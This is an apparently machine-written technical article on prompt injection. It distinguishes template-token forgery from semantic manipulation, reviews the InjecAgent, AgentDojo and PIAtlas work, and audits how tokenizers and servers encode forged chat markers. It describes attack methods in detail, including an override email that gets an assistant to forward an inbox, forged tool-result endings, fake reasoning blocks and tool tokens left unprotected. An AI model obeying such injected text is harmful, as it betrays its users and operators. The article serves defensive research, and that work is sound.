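# Template-token forgery and semantic manipulation in prompt injection evaluations

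## How a chat model's input is put together

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, in which text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, makes the model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its user's or operator's. The term dates from 2022. The attack matters more now that models run as agents, which call tools to read mail, move money or edit files and then take in whatever those tools return.

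Attackers can use template-token forgery, which copies the markers that show a model where one speaker stops and another starts, or semantic manipulation, which relies on the meaning of the text, such as a pretext or a claim of authority. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of the input a chat model receives, which is plainer than a chat window suggests.

### From messages to tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, usually a word or a piece of one. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. Each number has a corresponding vector, a list of values learned in training, and the model receives the text only as these vectors. This is also true of models trained for conversation. The chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging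 Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's library for running models.

Most vocabulary entries are ordinary tokens, used for all normal text. A few are special tokens, reserved for markers that show where a message begins or ends, or whose it is. Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a special token for the start of a message, marked in text by a twelve-character string. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, point out that this string can reach the model either as the one special token or as six ordinary tokens that spell it out. Both versions decode to the same text, so they look identical in a log of the conversation. But the model receives a single learned vector for the special token and six different vectors for the ordinary ones. Which version it receives depends on how the server's tokenizer is set up.

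*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, uses a short exchange with an email assistant that shows where these tokens go. In the system message, the developer tells the model that it is an email assistant and lists the functions it can call, including one to read an email and one to forward it. The user asks for the latest email, and the model replies with a call to the reading function. The application runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. The result is an email from Bob, who wants to meet at ten.

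At this point the application holds a list of four messages, each with a role and some content. A chat template, which is a set of formatting rules specific to the model, turns the list into one sequence. Suppose the template uses Chat Markup Language (ChatML), which OpenAI published in 2023. The sequence starts with a special token that opens a message, followed by ordinary tokens for the word "system", a line break and the developer's text. A second special token closes the message. The request follows in the same format, with the word "user" in place of "system". The model's function call and Bob's email come next, each labeled with its role. Finally, the template adds another opening token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this last addition, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

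That makes nine special tokens, not counting any that a template uses to wrap function calls. All other tokens are ordinary, including those in the role names. Formats also differ between models. Hugging Face's guide shows two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One puts a marker before and after each user message, while the other uses a separate marker for each speaker.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) stress in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that the model's architecture has no separate channel for tool results. Bob's email passes through the same layers as the developer's instructions, and only the markers and role names around it show that it came from outside.

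### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

Roles began as a formatting trick. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, recall that in 2020 GPT-3 might respond to a bare arithmetic question with another arithmetic question, because it just continued the text. People learned to write "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, so that an answer became the natural continuation. ChatGPT turned those typed labels into markers that software inserts and users cannot change. Developers later added roles for tool results and the model's private reasoning.

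Roles now also determine whose instructions take priority. Wallace and colleagues argued in 2024 that many attacks worked because models gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They proposed an instruction hierarchy in which system messages rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool results. A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it should refuse a request to sell a car for a dollar.

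OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, has a finer ranking. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System messages, which only OpenAI can write, come next, followed by the developer's messages, the user's messages, and default guidelines, which developers and users can set aside. Tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority unless an instruction with authority delegates some to them. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention this order.

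Such a ranking depends on the model attributing each passage to the right source. A request to forward the whole inbox is legitimate in a user message but has no authority in a tool result, even if the wording is the same. The application assigns each passage's role, but the model has to infer it from the token sequence.

In principle this is easy. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model only needs to look back to the most recent special token and read the role name after it, which a two-layer network could do. But training does not guarantee that a model learns this rule. In normal conversations, short instructions tend to come from users and structured data from tools, so a model that judges by style will nearly always be right. The two methods give different answers only when someone writes text in the style of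 another role.

### Injection and jailbreaking

In the example from Wallace and colleagues, Bob's email discusses a meeting and then tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and forward every email in the inbox to Bob, which the assistant does. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the conversation and plants an instruction in something the model will read. A job applicant does the same by hiding a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate.

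In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's user, who types an instruction meant to override the developer's. For example, a customer might tell a sales chatbot to forget its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. A model can reasonably treat every instruction in a web page as suspect, but it would not be useful if it treated every user instruction that way, so a defence has to handle the two cases differently.

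Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, which aims to get past the safety behaviour that a developer has trained into the model, usually so that the user can obtain prohibited content. A jailbreak need not conflict with any instruction in the conversation, whereas an injection does, although the requested action may be harmless in itself. Forwarding mail is part of an email assistant's job, so safety training may have nothing to catch in Bob's request, which is a problem because it comes from Bob. The two kinds of attack can share techniques, and Edelman and colleagues list several studies that use forged markers to strengthen jailbreaks.

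### The comparison with SQL injection

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its ChatML format makes the source of each piece of text explicit, which gives an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". A ChatML conversation can be written as a list, with each marker a separate entry labelled as a token and the message texts as plain strings in between, or as a single string containing both markers and messages. In the same note, OpenAI called the single-string form unsafe, because a user can type a marker's characters into a message and software that reads the string cannot distinguish them from a real marker. The company compared this to SQL injection.

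SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command, so a visitor who types SQL syntax can change the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately. The database never interprets the text as part of the command, whatever characters it contains. ChatML's list form applies the same idea by keeping markers separate from text.

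In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. A database engine treats commands and data as different kinds of thing, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model has no such division and only predicts the next token. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to limit the damage that a successful attack can do.

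Wallace and colleagues compared language models to operating systems, where ordinary programs run with restricted rights and only the kernel, the core of the system, has full control. Language models, they wrote, behaved as if every instruction ran with the kernel's rights. To fix this, they trained models on examples of the hierarchy. Such training makes a model more likely to respect a boundary but doesn't guarantee it, as a parser does.

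The comparison therefore applies to the tokenizer but not to the model. Server software can guarantee that untrusted text never becomes a special token, much as a parameterised query guarantees that a visitor's text never becomes a command. It cannot guarantee how the model will respond to the ordinary tokens in that text, whether they spell out an imitation marker or make a convincing request.

### How two benchmarks score an attack

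Researchers usually measure an injection by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker asked. They have relied heavily on two benchmarks from 2024, which define success differently.

Qiusi Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the text of one review is an instruction to book an appointment. The agent is given the poisoned result as if it had already fetched the reviews, and is tested on what it does next. For the 30 instructions that aim at direct harm, such as a bank transfer or an unlocked front door, the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the tool that the instruction requires. The other 32 aim to steal data, so the agent must first call a tool that retrieves the data, whose output GPT-4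 simulates, and then send the data to the attacker.

Some agents produce output that fits neither outcome, for instance by repeating the user's original call. InjecAgent's main figure, ASR-valid, excludes these outputs, while a second figure, ASR-all, includes them. A rate from this benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which figure it is.

InjecAgent also has an "enhanced" setting, which puts a fixed sentence before the attacker's instruction telling the agent to disregard everything earlier. The sentence is ordinary text with no markers. It raised the attack success rate from 24% to 47% against an agent running on GPT-4 but lowered it from 11% to 3% against Claude 2. Both models are long obsolete, but their opposite results show that a success rate applies only to the wording and model tested.

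*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on whole tasks. It has four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank) and 97 user tasks. Pairing each task with the attacker goals for the same environment gave 629 security cases, and Hofer and colleagues put the current number at over 900. The agent has to choose its own tools, sometimes making as many as 18 calls, and encounters the injection in an email or file. When it finishes, a program checks the environment's state to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

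AgentDojo reports the attacker's success alongside two measures of usefulness. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. A defence that blocks every injection by making the agent much less capable will score poorly on these two measures.

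AgentDojo has a stricter standard for a successful attack than InjecAgent. If an agent follows an injection and calls the transfer tool but gets the account number wrong, the attack would probably count as a success in InjecAgent and a failure in AgentDojo. A low attack success rate in AgentDojo can therefore reflect the agent's mistakes as well as its resistance to injection. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

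Both benchmarks record what an agent did but not why. Suppose Bob's email had contained both forged markers and a plausible reason for forwarding the inbox, and the assistant had complied. Either benchmark would count one success, whether the assistant treated the email as a message from its user or treated it as Bob's text and complied because of the reason he gave. A defence that removes forged markers would help only in the first case.

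## What counts as forgery and what counts as persuasion

Bob's email could have worked because of its forged markers or because of its plausible reason. To find out which, a tester has to keep the attacker's request the same and change only how the email presents it.

Suppose an email assistant is summarising an inbox, and one message contains a request to send the meeting notes to an outside address. The simplest version is a one-line command. An attacker can make compliance more likely without changing the request. The attacker can copy the markers of the model's chat template, so that the email seems to end and the request seems to come in a new user or system message. The server's tokenizer determines which tokens the model receives for those markers, and this is a separate variable. The attacker can also leave the markers out and write the request in short, direct sentences, the way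 users write to their assistants. Or the attacker can write openly as an outsider and give a reason, such as an auditor needing the notes by noon.

An injection that copies the chat template's markers is template-token forgery, regardless of how the tokenizer encodes them. One that imitates the user's writing style without copying the markers is role spoofing. Giving the model a reason to follow the injected instruction is semantic manipulation.

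Edelman and colleagues use the instruction hierarchy to distinguish forgery from persuasion. Role spoofing exploits the hierarchy, because the model still obeys its user but misjudges which text the user wrote. A made-up scenario or excuse gets the model to ignore or forget the hierarchy. A model that ranked instructions perfectly would therefore resist the story about the auditor but could still obey a forged user message.

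### The PIAtlas taxonomy

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) builds a taxonomy called PIAtlas around this kind of comparison, with the meeting-notes request as its running example. It derives its classes from a simplified account of what a model does with an instruction it finds in its input, rather than by grouping known attacks. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against the instructions it already has, weighs any reasons for complying, judges the request in light of its situation, and chooses the form of its response. The taxonomy has one class for each of these six decisions, because each depends on a different part of the text, which an attacker can change while leaving the request and the other parts alone.

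| Class | What the attacker changes | How the email would present the request |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | It tells the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions first |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | It puts a label before the request, as if the system had sent it |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | It encodes the request and asks the assistant to decode it |
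| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The sender claims to be the system administrator |
| Scenario framing | The situation | It tells the assistant that it is now an AI with no rules |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | It demands a reply that opens with a word of agreement |

The taxonomy leaves out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, and how the attacker found the wording. White text in a CV, for example, is a delivery method that hides the instruction from the recruiter, but the model receives it as ordinary text.

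Damianakis and Psounis label spans rather than whole attacks. A span is the shortest stretch of text that changes one part, so one email can belong to several classes. Annotators first decode any hidden text, then test for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing, social engineering and instruction manipulation, in that order. Even a bare command counts as instruction manipulation, so almost every injection carries that label, and the label alone distinguishes very little.

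The choice of six classes is heuristic, and Damianakis and Psounis accept that social engineering and scenario framing could reasonably be merged. As a check, they went through the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. This is limited evidence, because they did the sorting themselves and assigned 709 of the categories, nearly half, to other subjects such as the attacker's goal.

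### Structural spoofing and social engineering

Structural spoofing works, on this account, because post-training teaches a model to trust the format of a conversation. Damianakis and Psounis divide it into five techniques according to what the attacker imitates:

- a role label or separator line in plain text
- the chat template's own tokens
- a container for trusted data, such as JSON that poses as the application's configuration
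- earlier turns of the conversation
- the result of a tool call or a retrieval.

Only copying the chat template's tokens is always template-token forgery. The other techniques may involve no marker from the template at all.

Social engineering gives the model a reason to comply. Its seven techniques follow principles of human persuasion and are partly based on a list of forty persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues drew from social science in 2024. An attacker can claim authority, appeal to emotion, create urgency or make threats, offer a legitimate-sounding purpose, build on something small the model has already agreed to, claim that everyone else complies, or argue that the model has a duty to help. These arguments can include false claims, such as that an outside address is the user's registered backup. Damianakis and Psounis suggest that models are susceptible because they learned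 from human writing and were trained to be helpful.

Structural spoofing and social engineering can both invoke authority, so the distinction depends on how the text conveys it. A span is structural spoofing if it conveys authority through tags, tokens, formatting or fake tool output, such as a "System:" label in front of the request. It is social engineering if it claims authority in a prose sentence, such as when a sender writes that they are the system administrator.

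This distinction is useful in practice because a stranger's claim to be an administrator is still part of their email, and an application can check it against its own records. A forged label, by contrast, is meant to make the model read the request as a separate message from a trusted source.

Semantic manipulation is somewhat broader than social engineering. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish social engineering, which uses a real-world purpose, from scenario framing, which uses a fictional world or a new persona for the model. Both gain compliance through what the text says.

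### How reliably the labels apply

Damianakis and Psounis applied these rules to 8,663 texts. Of these, 4,663 were attack templates from thirteen benchmarks. The other 4,000 came from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with live defences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each text in a separate call and quoted the words on which it based each label. More than 99.5% of the quotations appear word for word in the text.

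To check the model's labels, the first author labelled 300 of the texts without seeing those labels or the source of each text. The micro-averaged F1 score between the two sets of labels was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. This score pools the labels from all the texts and drops below 1 when labels are missing or superfluous. The model and the author assigned exactly the same classes to 87% of the texts, but exactly the same techniques to only 56%. Class labels are therefore a much safer basis for comparisons than technique labels.

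Structural spoofing was easy to recognise. The model found it in 169 of the 300 texts and the author found it in 167. The model found social engineering somewhat more often than the author did, in 142 texts compared with 131. They never differed on whether a claim of authority was structure or prose.

The check has a large gap, though, because the only human annotator also helped write the rules, so it is unclear whether outsiders would apply them the same way. Consistent labels also establish only that a reader can recognise a construction in a text. An experiment is needed to test whether that construction made a model comply.

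### Borderline cases

Most of the difficult cases involve text that imitates a source without copying a marker. The simplest example is a plain "System:" label, which Damianakis and Psounis class as structural spoofing. To measure what forged markers add to an attack, Zhan and colleagues used a baseline injection that had plain labels like this one but no template markers. Both choices are reasonable, but only the first treats the label as a structural attack. CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from 2024, puts prose claims and fake system tags in a single category, "system mode", so its results for that category cannot show which of the two worked on a model.

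Fabricated dialogue is an invented exchange, for example one in which the user asks the assistant to send notes to an outside address and the assistant agrees. It counts as structural spoofing if the attacker writes out the turns. A sentence claiming the assistant agreed earlier is social engineering, and an order about what the assistant must say next is output coercion.

Damianakis and Psounis classify a single forged user message in a less intuitive way. They call it structural spoofing if it has a role label or token, but social engineering if it merely sounds like the user, because they see the latter as a claim of authority in prose. Edelman and colleagues would call both role spoofing, since both pose as the user. Their scheme distinguishes structural cues, such as markers and formatting, from content cues, such as meaning and writing style, and an attacker can use either kind to impersonate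 someone.

In a fake completion, the attacker writes what looks like the end of the assistant's answer and then adds a new instruction, as though the user's task were finished. This is also structural spoofing in PIAtlas. The text may contain no chat-template marker, but it suggests a boundary between turns by implying that the assistant has already spoken.

Counterfeit tool results imitate a function's return value, an error message or a retrieved document. The security company PromptArmor disclosed a 2024 attack on Slack's AI assistant in which the injected text imitated a system error with a link for logging in again. Describing the same false error in an ordinary sentence would be social engineering. OpenAI's ranking gives tool results no authority of their own, so an attacker who already controls one gains credibility by imitating another, but no higher rank.

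Forging the end of a tool result is more ambitious. The security company HiddenLayer disclosed a February 2026 attack on the OpenClaw agent in which a web page imitated the agent's control sequences. The page included a forged end to the tool result, a forged user turn and forged reasoning. If a model accepts the forged ending as real, it may treat everything after it as coming from outside the web page.

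Notice tags present a passage of prose as a message for the model. Damianakis and Psounis count them as structural spoofing even when the tag names no system source. They classify an HTML comment as delivery, not structural spoofing, if its only effect is to hide text from human readers. An instruction written as JSON or code that doesn't pretend to be system data is obfuscation.

The hardest case is forged reasoning, where the attacker imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers and makes that reasoning conclude that the notes should be sent. PIAtlas classifies a reasoning block in the assistant's voice as structural spoofing, the same argument in the attacker's own voice as social engineering, and an order to reach that conclusion as output coercion. But the forgeries that Ye and colleagues tested depended on style, and they lost most of their effect when a rewrite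 removed it but kept the argument.

PIAtlas has no class for style. Its rules classify text that sounds like the user, without a label, as social engineering, and text that sounds like the model's own reasoning as structural spoofing. For studying how models attribute text, it is better to treat style as a variable separate from both the markers and the argument.

### AgentDojo's "important message"

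One of AgentDojo's attack templates counts as both forgery and persuasion. It encloses the injection in a tag that presents it as information for the model. The enclosed text is written as an important message from the user. It names both the user and the model, includes a request to do something before starting the original task, and ends with the user's signature.

Damianakis and Psounis label the tag structural spoofing and the impersonation social engineering. The extra step and the claim of importance are instruction manipulation. Such mixtures are common, and 428 of the 4,663 benchmark templates combine structural spoofing and social engineering.

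The template copies no marker from a chat template, so it is not template-token forgery. A server that re-encodes forged markers would leave it unchanged. To find out whether the tag, the user's name or the extra step made an agent obey, a tester would have to remove them one at a time while keeping the request the same.

### Forged markers in other taxonomies

Older schemes rarely treat forgery as a category. Of the 29 that Damianakis and Psounis compare in their main table, only eight name structural spoofing. The other 21 omit it, mention it only in examples, or list it as one option among several. Most schemes classify attacks by features such as the text's route into the system or the harm it causes, rather than by how the attacker builds the text.

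This is still true of the best-known standards. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published the third version of its Top 10 risks for language model applications on August 4, 2026, and prompt injection again ranked first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The entry on prompt injection describes attacks by delivery surface, by how they spread and by encoding. OWASP discusses forged structure only in the advice on defences, which covers attackers who mimic the marks an application uses to show where text came from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised its 2025 taxonomy by the attacker's objectives and capabilities, and none of its categories corresponds to structural spoofing.

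MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an entry in the US non-profit's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines prompt injection by its effect, as malicious input that makes a model "act in unintended ways". A separate entry, *Special Character Sets*, treats delimiters as something an adversary may discover and exploit later. Damianakis and Psounis count ATLAS among the eight schemes because of an entry on planting false documents in a retrieval database. Planting such documents forges a source but not a role marker, so the count of eight overstates how many schemes cover template-token forgery.

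A category's name can be a poor guide to what it covers. Cisco's 2025 taxonomy lists "semantic manipulation" and "token exploitation" as kinds of jailbreak but defines neither, so Damianakis and Psounis had to classify them by name alone. The security company CrowdStrike describes "special token injection" as mimicking the role identifiers and hidden delimiters that AI systems use to organise their input. An attack can fit that description even if no special token reaches the model. Edelman and colleagues are clearer that their "fake special tokens" are ordinary tokens that spell out something resembling a marker.

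### The same text as different tokens

PIAtlas cannot make this distinction either, because Damianakis and Psounis labelled text, so a copied marker gets the same label whichever tokens the model receives. They also note that a forgery may succeed on one model and fail on another. Differences in how servers encode the markers could explain part of that variation, but the labels cannot separate this effect from differences between the models.

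A complete description therefore needs a second axis for how the tokenizer encodes the text. Zhan and colleagues varied this by building prompts with identical characters in which the forged markers were either special tokens or ordinary ones.

Of the constructions above, the second axis applies only to copied chat-template markers and tool-protocol tokens (vocabulary entries that mark tool calls, tool results or reasoning).

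| How the email presents the request | Class in PIAtlas | Could part of it become a special token or tool-protocol token? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied chat-template markers | Structural spoofing | Yes, depending on the tokenizer |
| Plain "System:" label | Structural spoofing | No |
| Fabricated dialogue or fake completion | Structural spoofing | Only if it includes copied markers |
| Counterfeit tool result | Structural spoofing | Only if it copies the model's tool markers |
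| AgentDojo's notice tag | Structural spoofing | No |
| Forged reasoning | Structural spoofing | Only if it copies the model's reasoning markers |
| Unlabelled message in the user's voice | Social engineering | No |
| Claim to be the administrator | Social engineering | No |

"Structural spoofing" is too broad a label for judging a tokenizer-level defence, because such a defence can change the model's input only where the attacker has copied one of the tokenizer's reserved strings. It has no effect on plain labels or notice tags, even though both are structural, or on persuasive reasons.

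## How servers encode markers found in untrusted text

A forged marker may become a special token or a tool-protocol token, depending on the software between the application and the model. The most important factor is whether that software applies the chat template before or after it splits text into tokens.

Suppose an agent running on Qwen3 fetches a web page whose author has typed the twelve-character marker that opens a message. The marker reaches the agent's server as text.

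### From a tool result to token ids

The application stores the page as the content of a message whose role is "tool". At this stage the page has its own field, so a program can identify exactly which characters came from outside.

The server then applies the chat template, which for open models is usually a small program written in the templating language Jinja. The program outputs a single string, in which the marker from the web page consists of the same characters as the template's own markers.

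Next, a tokenizer turns the string into ids, each the number of an entry in its vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the reference page for its low-level tokenizer library, lists four stages. A normalizer cleans up the raw text, a pre-tokenizer cuts it into words, a model cuts the words into smaller pieces and looks up their ids, and a post-processor adds any final tokens.

Markers bypass most of the normal tokenization process. Developers usually add them to a vocabulary after building it, and the tokenizer keeps these "added tokens" on a separate list so that it never splits them. It searches the text for every string on the list, replaces each match with a single id, and sends only the remaining text through the word-splitting stages.

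The search compares only characters, so it gives the marker in the web page the same id as the markers from the template. If the page also copies the closing marker and the role name, the model may receive the same ids that a real new message would produce.

By then the server cannot treat them differently, because the template's output has no record of where each character came from. OpenAI pointed out this weakness in ChatML's single-string form. According to the documentation for llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, telling real markers from injected ones "becomes impossible" at this point. The tokenizer and any filter or log after the template receive only the string.

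When a server renders the template before tokenizing, it can't neutralize a marker in a web page by first encoding the page with ordinary tokens. It has to turn those tokens back into text to put the page into the template, and they decode to the same characters. When the server tokenizes the finished prompt, it finds the marker again and encodes it as the special token. The defence therefore belongs "at the tokenizer call rather than in the string", as Zhan and colleagues put it.

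### Defaults in common software

Hugging Face's Transformers library has an option for this problem, `split_special_tokens`, which is off by default according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* page for Transformers. By default, the tokenizer turns the text of a beginning-of-sentence token into that one token, but turning the option on splits the same text into three ordinary tokens.

The option dates from August 2023, but Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, learned of it only a year later, from a post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy argued that parsing special tokens out of input text leads to "footguns at best and LLM security vulnerabilities at worst", and compared the problem to SQL injection. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) tried the option on Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The tokenizer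 encoded the marker for an assistant message as a single id, 32001, by default, and as six other ids with the option on.

Willison also thought it would be better to use the Transformers function that applies a chat template, which "should correctly handle this", but he asked for confirmation. Later evidence suggests otherwise. When Zhan and colleagues put tool-protocol markers inside messages and applied the models' own templates, the prompts for many popular models contained the markers' single ids.

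The option is also awkward to use, because it applies to all the text in a call to the tokenizer. If a server turns it on for a finished prompt, the tokenizer will split the template's real markers along with the forged ones, and the model will receive a conversation without any real boundaries. The option helps only if the server tokenizes untrusted text separately, which may be why almost nobody uses it. *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, a talk by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe 2025 security conference, reports that about 0% of open models enable the protection and that inference software will not start with it enabled.

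OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, is stricter, because its encoding function by default raises an error if the text contains the string of a special token. Developers can use `allowed_special` to list the special tokens that text may produce, or pass an empty `disallowed_special` to turn off the error, so that marker strings become ordinary tokens.

LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, uses the same strict default in a function that splits long documents into chunks, according to its reference page *from tiktoken encoder*. With that setting, the function stops with an error if a document quotes a marker.

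PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, instead calls tiktoken with the error turned off, so any marker in the text becomes ordinary tokens. It then adds the beginning and end tokens by id rather than writing them as text, so text can't produce a special token.

In llama.cpp, the safeguard is in the template engine. The documentation for the project's earlier template library, Minja, lists the "glaring" injection risks of current templates as out of scope. The newer engine has a feature called input marking, which flags all text that comes from a message. When a template appends one string to another, the engine stores them as separate parts, each with its own flag. A server can then look for markers only in the parts that came from the template.

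Input marking has gaps. If a template merges strings with a join function, the result counts as input only if every string did, so a mixture of developer text and untrusted text counts as trusted. A developer also has to turn the feature on, and the flags are useful only if the server keeps the parts separate until it has tokenized them. In a 2026 version of llama.cpp's chat code, the function that applies a template joined the parts into one plain string, which discarded the flags.

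llama.cpp's server has a separate `/tokenize` endpoint that converts text into token ids. It used to always treat marker strings as special tokens. The code change *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint (#14783)* lets the caller treat them as plain text instead, but treating them as special tokens is still the default.

vLLM, another program for serving open models, passes forged markers through. Zhan and colleagues tested six chat and tool markers on version 0.11.0, first in user messages and then in tool results, and all six reached the model as single reserved ids. An advisory on an unrelated flaw, OSV's *GHSA 69j4 grxj j64p*, indicates why. (OSV is a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software.) vLLM normally applies the template first and tokenizes afterwards, and the flaw was that a request could make it do both at once.

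Ding and colleagues showed that forged markers can also crash vLLM and other inference servers when a text message spells out an image or video placeholder. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) describes such a crash in vLLM versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0. The record concerns placeholders that arrive without an image or video, so it is not evidence that newer versions encode forged role markers differently.

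### Five ways to handle a marker in untrusted text

Most text that contains a marker is probably harmless. Programmers write tutorials about chat templates, report bugs in them and store them in code repositories, and agents read all of this material. Judging a remedy therefore requires checking how it affects legitimate quotations of markers as well as forgeries.

| Remedy | Harmless text that quotes a marker | Can the original be recovered? |
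|---|---|---|
| Reject the input | The model never receives it | Yes, because nothing changes the stored text |
| Delete the marker | The quotation disappears | No |
| Escape or alter its characters | The model receives a different string | Only if the change is reversible and software undoes it |
| Re-encode it | The model receives the same characters as ordinary tokens | Yes, by decoding the tokens |
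| Tokenize trusted and untrusted spans separately | Depends on how the server encodes the untrusted span | Yes |

The simplest remedy is to reject text that contains markers, but it is also the hardest on honest users. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of the coding-tools company Sourcegraph, krzysztop described a repository for learning about language models. Sourcegraph's assistant would not accept the repository's files as context because they contained a model's special tokens. krzysztop was told that this was an intended guardrail against prompt injection and that users could not turn it off. Rejection suits interfaces where a person can see the error and edit the text. An agent halfway through a task may have nobody to ask, and anyone who can put a marker on a page can stop the agent from reading it.

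Deleting markers lets the task continue but damages the text. StruQ, a 2025 defence that trains models to keep instructions and data apart, includes a filter that removes markers. Zhan and colleagues point out that such a filter gives the same output for a marker as for an empty string, so the output doesn't show whether a marker was there. For example, a tutorial that explains which marker opens a message would reach the model without that marker.

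Another participant in the Sourcegraph discussion suggested escaping, which web pages use to display code without running it. The software replaces a marker's characters with a harmless substitute that a person can usually still understand. But the model receives different characters from those in the file. If a coding agent edits and saves the file, the substitutes may end up in the code unless a later step reverses them. An escaping scheme also has to handle text that already contained the substitute, or reversing the change will turn that text into a marker.

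Re-encoding avoids these problems because it changes only the ids, not the text, but it makes the prompt longer. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, a forged block with four markers grew by 7 to 33 tokens, depending on the model. However, the model can still recognise the characters, so re-encoding removes most of the attack's success on some models and very little on others.

Separate tokenization lets a server apply re-encoding only to untrusted text. A server has to do both, so that the template's markers become special tokens and any others become ordinary ones. If it splits the prompt into trusted and untrusted spans but tokenizes both with the default settings, a forged marker will still become a special token. Re-encoding the whole prompt will destroy the real markers.

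Cutting the prompt into spans can also change how spaces are tokenized. Tokenizers often combine a space with the word after it, and some templates put a space before each message so that its first word gets the usual token. If the server tokenizes the template and the message separately, the space becomes a token by itself, according to llama.cpp's documentation. The effect seems slight. Zhan and colleagues tested 120 prompts per model with no re-encoded markers and found that span-by-span tokenization added at most one token for Qwen3-8B and none for Llama-3.1-8B.

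Templates that build a marker from the message itself, for example by putting the role field between two delimiters, can cause a more serious problem. llama.cpp's input marking treats the role field as input, so the assembled string does not work as a marker. A server that uses such a template would have to rewrite it first.

### Tool markers that the standard option misses

`split_special_tokens` doesn't cover every marker. A tokenizer's configuration declares each added token as `special:true` or `special:false`. The tokenizer encodes a match of either kind as a single id, but `split_special_tokens` splits only tokens declared `special:true`. According to Zhan and colleagues, tiktoken's `disallowed_special` has the same limit.

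The markers that open and close messages are usually `special:true`, while tool-protocol tokens are often `special:false`. In Qwen3-8B, the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning are all `special:false`. A server that applies the option to a web page will therefore split a forged new-message marker but leave a forged end-of-tool-result marker intact.

Developers probably have a practical reason for this choice. When software turns a model's output back into text, it can skip special tokens so that users don't see them. An agent framework needs the tool-call markers in that text to identify which tool to run, and a marker declared special might already have been removed. The setting also doesn't look like a security decision, since Hugging Face's documentation for adding tokens describes it as something that "mostly changes the normalization behavior".

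To find out how common the gap is, Zhan and colleagues audited the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. They encoded each added token's string twice, once with the option on and once with it off. If the string became a single id both times, the option had no effect on that token. They sorted these tokens by function instead of spelling because different developers write the same marker in different ways.

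They also checked whether an attacker could use each token. They put its string inside a message, applied the template, and counted the token only if its id appeared in the prompt but not when the message lacked the string. This excludes tokens that the template always adds. An attacker could still write an extra copy of one of those, so the count is a lower bound.

Many of the 400 models share a tokenizer configuration, and the audit found 67 configurations that behaved differently from one another. In 33 of them, the option left between 1 and 19 usable tool-protocol tokens whole, with a median of 4. These 33 include several of the most widely reused configurations, so they account for 255 of the 400 models, or 64%. The option missed a role marker in only four models.

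For the model families in their experiments and close relatives, Zhan and colleagues give separate counts, which include reasoning markers among the tool-protocol tokens.

| Models | Added tokens that the option leaves whole | Tool-protocol tokens among them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 14 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 (seven models) | 12 | 6 |
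| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 6 |
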